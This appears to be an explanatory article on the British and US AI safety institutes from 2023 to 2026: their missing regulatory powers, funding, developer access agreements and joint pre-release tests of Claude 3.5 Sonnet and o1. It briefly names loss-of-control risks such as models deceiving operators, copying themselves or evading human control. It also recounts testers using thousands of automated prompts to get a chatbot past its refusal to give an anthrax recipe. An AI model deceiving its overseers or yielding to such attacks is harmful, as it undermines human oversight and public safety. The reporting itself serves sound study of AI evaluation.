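# AI safety institutes without regulatory powers in Britain and the United States, and their renaming in 2025

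## What AI safety institutes are and what it means that they do not regulate

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches their risks. Most have no power to regulate the companies that build the models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in early November 2023, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted similar organisations in ten other countries.

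The British institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

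The two bodies started with similar tasks, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, promised that they would work "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By December 2026 they differed widely. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the reporter that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. UK AISI still publishes, and in October HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced a further £120 million for it in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham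 read from the institute's advice to a parliamentary committee, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Neither body has ever had legal power over AI developers, so the lack of such power cannot by itself explain the gap between them. What the institutes do and what kind of public body each was at the start may help explain it.

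### Frontier models and evaluations

An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking skills as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, testing a frontier model today also suggests what hacking skills free, downloadable models will have within a year.

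A model's abilities come from training, so its developer cannot list them in advance from the design, and somebody has to test the model to find them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when the British institute was founded, lists four areas for planned evaluations: models' usefulness to criminals and weapon-makers, harm to society (through bias or manipulation, for instance), weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without permission.

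Take the fear that a model could help an untrained person carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. A tester could recruit a hundred volunteers with no laboratory experience and choose a harmless procedure that calls for the same skills. Half the volunteers get the internet; the other half get the internet and the model. Suppose that 5 of the 50 succeed with the internet alone and 12 of the 50 succeed with the model. The model's contribution, which specialists call uplift, is then 24% minus 10%, or 14 percentage points. With groups this small the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 28 points, so the tester would need many more volunteers before telling a minister anything firm. (These numbers are invented, but the problem of small groups is a real one for studies of this design.)

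Uplift concerns what a model can do for someone who gets its full help. Ordinary users may not get that help, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so UK AISI tests the refusals too. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, describes a session in which its reporter watched four of the institute's staff test a chatbot. They asked it how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a detailed recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to repair the safeguard and reports back.

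Neither type of test can prove that a model is safe. A failed attempt to get past a safeguard may only mean that the testers were not clever enough or ran out of time, and a low score may mean that they did not know how to get the model to perform at its best. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said at the outset that evaluations are not pass/fail tests and may miss the limits of a system's capabilities, and that the institute would not designate any system as safe.

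### Why a government would run its own tests

Developers also test their models, and they know them better than any official does. Britain argued for a public tester because, in 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them. The companies followed no common standard of quality, and neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results. Some tests also require secret information. Checking whether a model gives correct advice about a weapon requires knowing the correct answer, which governments do not share with private firms. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, told the New York Times that companies could not "mark their own homework".

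The department also argued that governments must understand a technology to write sensible rules for it, and that in 2023 they did not understand AI well enough. On this view, the tests are useful even when they turn up nothing alarming, because officials learn how to run them.

Most of this value depends on timing. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix a fault or hold the model back. After release it may be too late, especially for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. But before release the model exists only on the developer's computers, so outsiders can test it only if the developer agrees. In 2023 the British government had only a pledge of "priority access" from leading companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the institute's continued reliance on developers' goodwill in November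 2026.

Government testing does not make all the results public, either. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, explained that UK AISI would publish only selected results and keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could tailor a model to the test. Members of the public therefore cannot fully check the institute's claims, just as they could not check the company's, but the institute has no product to sell.

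### Four kinds of public body

Suppose a developer plans to release a powerful model next month and declines to let outsiders test it. A public body's options depend on which of four kinds it is.

If a developer refuses to share a new model, a research body cannot obtain it. It can only study the developer's older models and publish what it finds, warn ministers, or announce the refusal.

A standards body writes down agreed ways of measuring things and agreed good practice. It could publish a recommended test for models of this type, but the developer could ignore it unless a law, an insurer or a large customer insisted on the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, is one such body. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last revised in September 2026, lists research, testing and evaluation, guidelines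 and standards, and help in applying good practice, but not orders or penalties.

An inspector with a legal right of access could demand a model, and a court could enforce the demand, but the inspector need not have any say over what happens next. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena evidence after a plane crash, but it can only recommend changes, and other agencies decide whether to impose them. House Republicans proposed a similar arrangement for AI late in 2026. Their bill, which ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* summarises, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, with no power to regulate or enforce rules.

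A regulator can fine companies or forbid what they plan to do. For example, a company must satisfy the drug regulator before it can sell a new medicine. An AI regulator with this power could block the release of a planned model.

Research bodies and standards bodies can study, measure and advise, but they are not regulators and cannot order, fine or forbid. UK AISI began as a research body. The department that founded it wrote that it was not a regulator, would not determine regulation and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It examines models much as an inspector would, but only when the developer invites it to. US AISI was closer to a standards body from the start because the government placed it inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security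 and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide testing environments for researchers and evaluate the most advanced models.

A body that tests products can also regulate them. The Associated Press drew a comparison with cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the results and shares them with the public. It also sets the national safety standards that manufacturers must meet, and its measurements inform those rules. The agency can buy a car from a dealer and test it without the manufacturer's cooperation. An AI institute is in roughly the same position with a model already on the market, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. The car agency doesn't have this problem because American manufacturers certify their own cars and need no government approval before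 selling them.

### Paying now in order to act later

The usual defence of a body that cannot act on its findings is that it has a readiness mandate, meaning that it builds knowledge, staff and tests now so that government can act later if risks prove real. The British institute's 2023 mission, to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, was a version of this. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that he would look at compulsory testing before release if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* (2026).

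Economists call the worth of keeping such a choice open its option value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can do nothing for the next five years, fund an institute for a total of £0.5 billion, or restrict AI developers at once, which would cost the economy £2.5 billion. If AI turns out to be seriously dangerous, an unprepared government will respond slowly and the country will lose £20 billion. With an institute's staff and tests the loss is £5 billion, and with restrictions already in force there is no loss. The expected cost of each policy is its own cost plus the probability of danger multiplied by the loss.

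| Policy | Price now | Loss if the danger is real | Expected cost at 10% probability | Expected cost at 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £20bn | £2.0bn | £10.0bn |
| Fund an institute | £0.5bn | £5bn | £1.0bn | £3.0bn |
| Restrict now | £2.5bn | £0 | £2.5bn | £2.5bn |

The institute is the best policy if the probability of danger is between about 3% and 40%, and a waste of money if it is lower. Somebody who puts the probability at 10% should therefore want the institute. Somebody who puts it at 50% should prefer restrictions, but would still much prefer the institute to nothing. This is part of why people who disagreed about the danger could support the same body.

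The table assumes that when the danger appears the institute will still exist and ministers will act on its findings. Let q be the probability that both are true. At a 10% chance of danger, the institute's expected cost becomes 2.5 − 1.5q billion pounds. If q is 1, this is the £1.0 billion in the table. If q is one-third, it is £2.0 billion, the same as doing nothing. Unlike a financial option, which the seller must honour, a readiness mandate is something nobody has to honour, so its value depends on how long it survives changes of government and political mood, and on whether anyone uses it.

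### Executive decision and statute

How hard a body is to remove depends partly on who created it. A minister or president can set up an office within an existing department in days by executive decision, using money and staff the department already controls. A successor can rename the office, give it other work or close it just as quickly. A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its duties. A minister or president cannot then remove the body or its duties without another act.

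A body can be established by statute and still have no regulatory power. Congress established NIST by statute in 1901, and it has no general power to punish anyone. Regulatory power, however, usually requires a statute, since a government can rarely fine a company or seize its property without a law that permits it. A body that the executive creates on its own will therefore nearly always start without such powers, even if its founders wanted them. The legislature can still underfund a statutory body, and the executive can leave its leadership vacant.

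Both institutes came from executive decisions. According to the title of its announcement, the Commerce Department created US AISI at the direction of the president. The institute was to support work that he had assigned to the department in an executive order the same week. The agency that housed it had a basis in statute, but the institute itself did not. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). To become law, a bill must then pass the full House and the Senate and go to the president.

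UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, and it is still a directorate of the science department. In the founding paper, the government called it "a new institution established for the long-term" and promised it steady annual funding until the end of the decade, provided it could show a continuing need for the money. No act of Parliament backed that promise. A notice above the paper on the government's website now attributes it to the Sunak Conservative government of 2022 to 2024.

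## 2023–2024: Britain sets up a testing institute with no powers

The taskforce that became UK AISI was at first more concerned with building and using AI than with testing it. In April 2023 ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. The taskforce's job was to speed up Britain's capability in this technology, according to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Its early focus would be on public services, according to UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*. Ministers modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and it reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

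Safety research soon became the taskforce's main focus. Ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as chair, and the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that the taskforce would lead research on the safety of these models. In June Rishi Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). By September the government had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce.

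Matt Clifford, an investor who represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley summit, explained the hurry to MPs a week after it, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then its best model, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment and to have abilities nobody could predict. He thought existing models posed relatively low risk, so the taskforce was preparing for models that did not yet exist.

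He also doubted that developers would voluntarily keep testing so carefully. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which Clifford called responsible, but it had no serious competitor at the time. With rivals in the market, each month of testing would delay customers' access to the new model.

On 26 October 2023 Sunak announced that the taskforce would become permanent, and on 2 November, the second day of the summit, it became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's safety researchers moved to the institute, while its work on finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the British AI industry stayed with policy officials in the science department. The body had now had three names since April, and a committee chair complained of "continual name changes", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

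### The founding paper

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute three functions. It would evaluate advanced models and do research that companies and universities were neglecting, such as why testers sometimes underestimate what a model can do. It would also pass information between people who had no good way of sharing it. Developers had no clear way to tell the government about risks, and competition law limited what they could tell one another, so the department suggested that the institute act as a trusted intermediary. The institute also housed the secretariat for an international report on the science of AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair.

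The department defined "AI safety" broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, social or economic. It defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI models and systems from attack. Both were within the institute's remit. In 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name.

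Early work fitted the broad definition of safety. At the summit, the researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the person asking seemed to be working class. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he considered bias a safety risk, but said governments disagreed about how broadly to define safety. Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, admitted that much of the work shown at the summit had not yet been peer reviewed.

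The paper did not specify what the institute would do for regulators beyond giving them insights. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Mian whether it would issue technical guidance to them, as Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, had just said the American institute would. Mian replied that it was too early for a definitive answer. He thought the institute might study whether AI in financial decisions could endanger the financial system, and then give its findings to the relevant regulators. British regulators would not be obliged to act on them.

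The £100 million covered the financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25, and the promised long-term funding would repeat the second year's amount every year. An even split would make that about £50 million a year. The institute's parent department had just over 2,000 staff, about 120 of them in teams that worked only on AI. The institute reported to the secretary of state, who would update Parliament, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. MPs could question ministers about the institute, but it had no legal duty to report to MPs.

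### Understanding before rules

The institute suited a government that did not want to legislate yet. In a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) of March 2023, ministers had proposed that existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines, apply five general principles to AI in their fields. Mian told MPs that these regulators could deal with most harms from AI with their existing powers, but that there was a gap in the safety of frontier models, which ministers set up the institute to fill. At the end of the summit, Sunak argued that the government could not regulate the technology until it could test what models could do (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). His AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said that there would be no AI bill in the next session of Parliament.

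Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, defended this policy on 13 December, in another session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). No country fully understood the risks, she said, and a hasty law could stifle innovation, as some member states feared the European Union's AI Act would. Her most practical argument was that a British law takes about a year to pass, and she expected the next set of models within six months. The institute already existed and could start testing at once, whereas officials in Brussels had told her that their equivalent would not be fully working for two or three years. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

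The time needed to pass a law is a good reason to start with an institute, but a weaker reason not to draft a bill in the meantime. By Donelan's estimate, a bill introduced that December could have become law around the end of 2024, in time for the generation of models after the next one. The committee had already asked for a narrow AI bill, and the White Paper had foreseen a legal duty on regulators to take account of the government's principles. Clark asked what harm a one-clause bill on that duty would do. Donelan answered that it would be peculiar to legislate on only one aspect of AI.

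The policy was also circular, because ministers wanted the tests to show them what a law should contain, but without a law the testers could get unreleased models only from willing developers. A short act giving the institute a right of access would have solved this, and ministers could have written one without knowing how dangerous the models were. They did have a reason to hesitate. Most of the developers were American, and a company that disliked a compulsory British test could have released its model later in Britain than elsewhere.

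### Staff, computers and contracts

The AI Safety Institute said a year later that its staff had "no playbook" for what such an institute should be. They started with the taskforce's research team and recruited from universities and AI companies. Mian said officials had worried about attracting good people and were pleasantly surprised by the quality of the recruits. The institute also took over the taskforce's advisory board, which included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Some companies offered to lend staff, which could bring in knowledge the civil service lacked but could also make it harder for the institute to be independent of the firms whose models it tested.

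The department promised the institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computers that would include Isambard-AI, a new supercomputer in Bristol. The institute could run its own experiments there and test open-weight models, but it still needed an agreement with each developer to test closed models.

On 8 November 2023 officials were still negotiating these agreements with the three companies that had promised access in June. Clifford described the agreements as very complex, because they touched on trade secrets, intellectual property and security. Under one term, the companies would not log the testers' questions or use them to train later models. Without it, a tester who asked about a biological weapon might have taught a later model something, or shown the company what the state knew.

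The government did not ask for the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run or alter it independently. Clifford's principle was that testers should have a model in the same form as the public would. If the company planned to release a chatbot, testers could use the chatbot. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data, testers had to be able to do so too. If the company planned to publish the weights, testers needed the full model. This rule is sensible for predicting what ordinary customers could do, but it doesn't cover a thief who steals a closed model's weights and removes its safeguards, although the founding paper listed insecure weights among the weaknesses that the institute should study.

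The institute could not test every model, so its staff chose models by estimating how likely each was to have harmful capabilities. They looked at how much computing power the developer had used in training and how easily people would be able to get the model, according to *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In February 2024 the institute confirmed that it had begun testing and explained in a paper that it planned to assess new models both before and after release.

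### What the developers promised at Bletchley

In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models together before their release. Clifford told MPs that nine developers had signed up. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer, and Britain had added Mistral, a French company, and Elon Musk's xAI. He said they had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models, which he expected in 2024, for the most extreme risks before release.

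The published text was vaguer. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They agreed that developers and governments shared responsibility for assessing the risks of new models before and after release. But the text did not specify which models counted as the next generation, how long before release testers would get them, in what form, or what would happen if a developer refused. Perrigo (2023) reported the promise of early access in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, a Time magazine article whose summary called the details "light".

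The text also gave Britain a smaller role than Sunak's speech had suggested. Each government would see that outsiders tested the models developed in its own country, working with other governments where appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies, so responsibility for testing their models fell first to the United States, although governments reserved the right to protect their citizens from any model released in their countries. Britain's best claim to early access was therefore still the June 2023 pledge, which the companies had made to the taskforce. In the founding paper, the department could write only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

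China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but did not take part in the agreement on testing. Clifford denied there had been a disagreement. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, that Western ones did not serve customers in China, and that the testing was intrusive enough that it had to be between countries that already cooperated on security.

When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Clifford about the companies' promise, he said that it was not a law and that the developers could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

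### Who let the testers in

By the spring of 2024 MPs wanted to know whether the promise had led to any tests. In the House of Commons on 17 April, Donelan did not confirm which unreleased models the institute would test. Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed tests of a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described both events in its report at the end of May and noted that the government had still not named any model.

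On 20 May the institute published its first evaluation results, which covered five models that were already publicly available. It also made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use and adapt, according to a minister's answer to MPs on Parallel Parliament. It had agreed with its American counterpart to run at least one joint test, also on a publicly available model. The committee called tests of released models worthwhile, but the government had set up the institute to find dangerous abilities before models were released.

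The committee wrote that the lack of access described in the press report, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. It asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings and disclose whether any developer had declined to make changes. It also asked ministers to name any company that had refused access and give the company's justification. The MPs believed that a refusal would have broken the agreement reached at Bletchley.

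That would have been hard for an outsider to prove from the published text, because the promise had no deadline and did not define the models it covered. In April 2024 a developer could have said, perhaps truthfully, that its lawyers were still negotiating the access agreement, or that the model it had just released did not belong to the next generation.

At a second summit, in Seoul that May, 16 developers also agreed to assess and manage severe risks from their models and to be suitably open with outsiders, including governments, about how they did so. They were to report progress at a summit in France in early 2025.

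The Labour government elected in July 2024 answered the committee's questions. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, it said that work was continuing on agreements with developers for tests before and after release. It also promised to give the institute a statutory footing, but with the aim of strengthening its role in "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

The institute kept testing models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that by October 2025 it had tested more than 30, some before release and some after, all by voluntary arrangement (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ministers still did not say which companies had cooperated. In January 2026 a parliamentary questioner noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models.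 Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Some of this secrecy probably protects commercial information. It also follows from the institute's dependence on developers' goodwill. An institute without powers can put pressure on a reluctant developer by naming it publicly, as the committee had asked ministers to do, but the developer may then be less willing to hand over its next model.

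## 2023–2024: The United States puts its institute inside a measurement agency

Britain had to ask American companies for their models, but the US government could make rules for those companies. President Joe Biden used this power on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president the authority. Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report to the government. The department gave that job to one of its agencies and the testing of models to another, NIST, which had no power over companies. The American institute, set up inside NIST, therefore started without legal powers, like the British one, although the other agency had some.

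### What the order asked of companies and of NIST

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) covered workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI as well as safety. Its safety provisions centred on the "dual-use foundation model", meaning a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that could do many kinds of work, including work that seriously threatened security or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if safeguards kept ordinary users from reaching these abilities.

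The commerce secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A developer would have to report its training plans, its precautions against theft and who held the model's weights. It would also have to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what it had done in response. Anyone who owned a very large computer cluster would have to report its location and computing power.

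Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the developer had trained it mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real clusters run well below their maximum. The duty was aimed at the next generation of models. Most models then on the market had used about 10^25 operations, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at a Washington think tank.

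Developers only had to disclose information, including any bad test results. Biden set no pass mark and did not require developers to let government staff test their models or to get approval before releasing them.

NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines. It had to adapt its existing guides on AI risk and secure software to generative AI, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, draw up red-team testing procedures for developers, and help provide testing environments.

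One provision of the order did tie companies' disclosure duties to NIST's advice. Once NIST had published its guidance on red-team tests, developers would have to report how their models performed in tests that followed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for controlling exports, was to enforce the reporting duty, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*. Nine months later Kelly said that the bureau had not finished the rules. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code.

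### Why the institute went to NIST

NIST does scientific research as well as publishing standards, and its scientists have won Nobel Prizes. It was working on AI before the institute existed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* dates NIST's work on evaluating advanced models to the first Trump administration. Kelly told CSIS that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, had users around the world.

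Kelly argued that research, testing and guidance should inform one another, and that NIST had long combined them. Like British officials, she thought that existing regulators could deal with many uses of AI, such as lending decisions, and that the institute should concentrate on the frontier models on which those uses were built. She said the institute was not a regulator because it had to be nimble when the technology was so new and changed so fast.

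Companies had practical reasons to prefer NIST to a regulator. They help write its guidance and can ignore any of it that does not suit them, and NIST cannot fine them for faults its scientists find. They also gain if customers trust their products. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, pointed out that few people would buy an electric car with a 10% chance of bursting into flames. If several governments measured safety the same way, exporters would not have to repeat their tests for each country.

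The tester and the enforcer were not completely separate, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security was in the same department, and Kelly said the two agencies worked very closely and learned from each other's efforts. A cautious company lawyer would have wanted to know whether the bureau could see the testers' findings.

### Staff, money and a consortium

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named the institute's leaders on 7 February 2024, three months after announcing it, and launched a consortium of outside organisations the next day, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from the White House, where she had worked on the executive order, and had earlier helped to build a start-up. Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer. The head of safety was Paul Christiano,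 who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.

By May the institute had a presence in the San Francisco area, close to the leading developers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. In November it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI institutes there.

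The consortium had about 200 members at first and about 280 by July, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups and companies in industries such as health care and finance. Members joined task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards. Kelly hoped the consortium would improve the institute's tests and guidance and lead more organisations to use them.

Congress provided the institute's first money in March 2024, up to $10 million, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. In *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), published by Senator Todd Young's office, two Republican and two Democratic senators welcomed the money. They had told the Senate's appropriations committee that NIST would use it to hire staff, speed up its work on testing environments and pay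 for joint research. The $10 million was less than a sixth of the British institute's yearly budget. Congress passed none of the bills that would have established the American institute in law.

In the same year Congress cut NIST's total budget by more than 10%, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024), published by AIP, reports that the director told a House committee NIST had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes. NIST's buildings were in such poor repair that Americans for Responsible Innovation feared it would have to choose between its employees' safety and its core research. NIST had asked for another $47.7 million. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair, praised its work on AI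 but worried that new duties would distract a small agency from its main programmes. The government had put the institute in NIST partly for its scientific strength, and NIST was losing some of that strength as the institute began to hire.

### Draft guidance on misuse

NIST met its deadline. On 26 July 2024 it released its final guides on generative AI and secure software. The same day, the institute released a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and faked depictions of events. The draft set out seven objectives and 21 practices to help developers monitor and reduce these risks throughout a model's life. For example, the institute recommended that developers publish more about their tests and safeguards and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

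No company had to follow any of this. Allen suggested that customers might make it effective anyway, because a bank's chief technology officer, before buying a model from Google or Microsoft, could ask whether the company followed the practices. Kelly agreed and added that the US government was also a potential customer.

This would probably work better for some risks than for others. A bank has good reason to insist on a model that will not leak its customers' data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to use to make a biological weapon, because the victims would mostly be other people. A government has more reason to care about those victims, but developers could probably afford to lose its business unless it bought a great deal.

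The institute took comments on the draft for 45 days. Kelly expected to finish the guidance by the end of the year, though she said it would still need regular revision after that. The institute later released a second public draft, according to NIST.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2024 Kelly said that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on tests before release. She was referring to general promises, such as the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House a year earlier. On 29 August the institute announced specific agreements with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement did not include Google, Meta or xAI.

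Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024) described the agreements as not legally binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set up a framework for giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

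Access after release gave testers more time and let them see how the model behaved in real use. NIST did not say in the announcement what made a model "major", how long before release testers would get it, or whether they would get a version without safeguards.

A company could legally refuse to share a model with US AISI. The institute, like its British counterpart, could then only test the public version later or publicise the refusal. The executive order still required the company to report its own test results if the model was large enough, but this did not let the government check them.

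The companies also had a reason to sign, because a company that already let government scientists test its models could more easily argue that a law was unnecessary. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that pressure for regulation was growing and that California was considering a controversial AI bill.

### The joint tests of late 2024

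UK AISI had already tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, before its release, and shared the results with US AISI, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says that the testers probably had very limited access to the model, and that users with more time might later bring out dangerous abilities the testers had missed.

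That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded version of the same model before Anthropic released it on 22 October. They published the results on 19 November, their first from parallel tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* states that each institute ran its own tests and that Anthropic received the findings before the release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. In December the institutes published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in the first three areas.

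In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model replied with a command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished the task or reached the step limit. According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and fixed any problems that were holding the model back before running the full set.

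When a user could easily check whether the model had succeeded, the institutes counted a task as solved if at least one of several attempts worked. In the hacking tests on o1 they allowed ten attempts. If a model had a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This way of counting suits hacking because only one attempt has to work.

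The table gives the main scores that the institutes published. The comparison models were already on the market.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model for Sonnet | o1 | Best comparison model for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving an AI model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
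| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American hacking test, Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few challenges, the standard error of each score is about seven percentage points.

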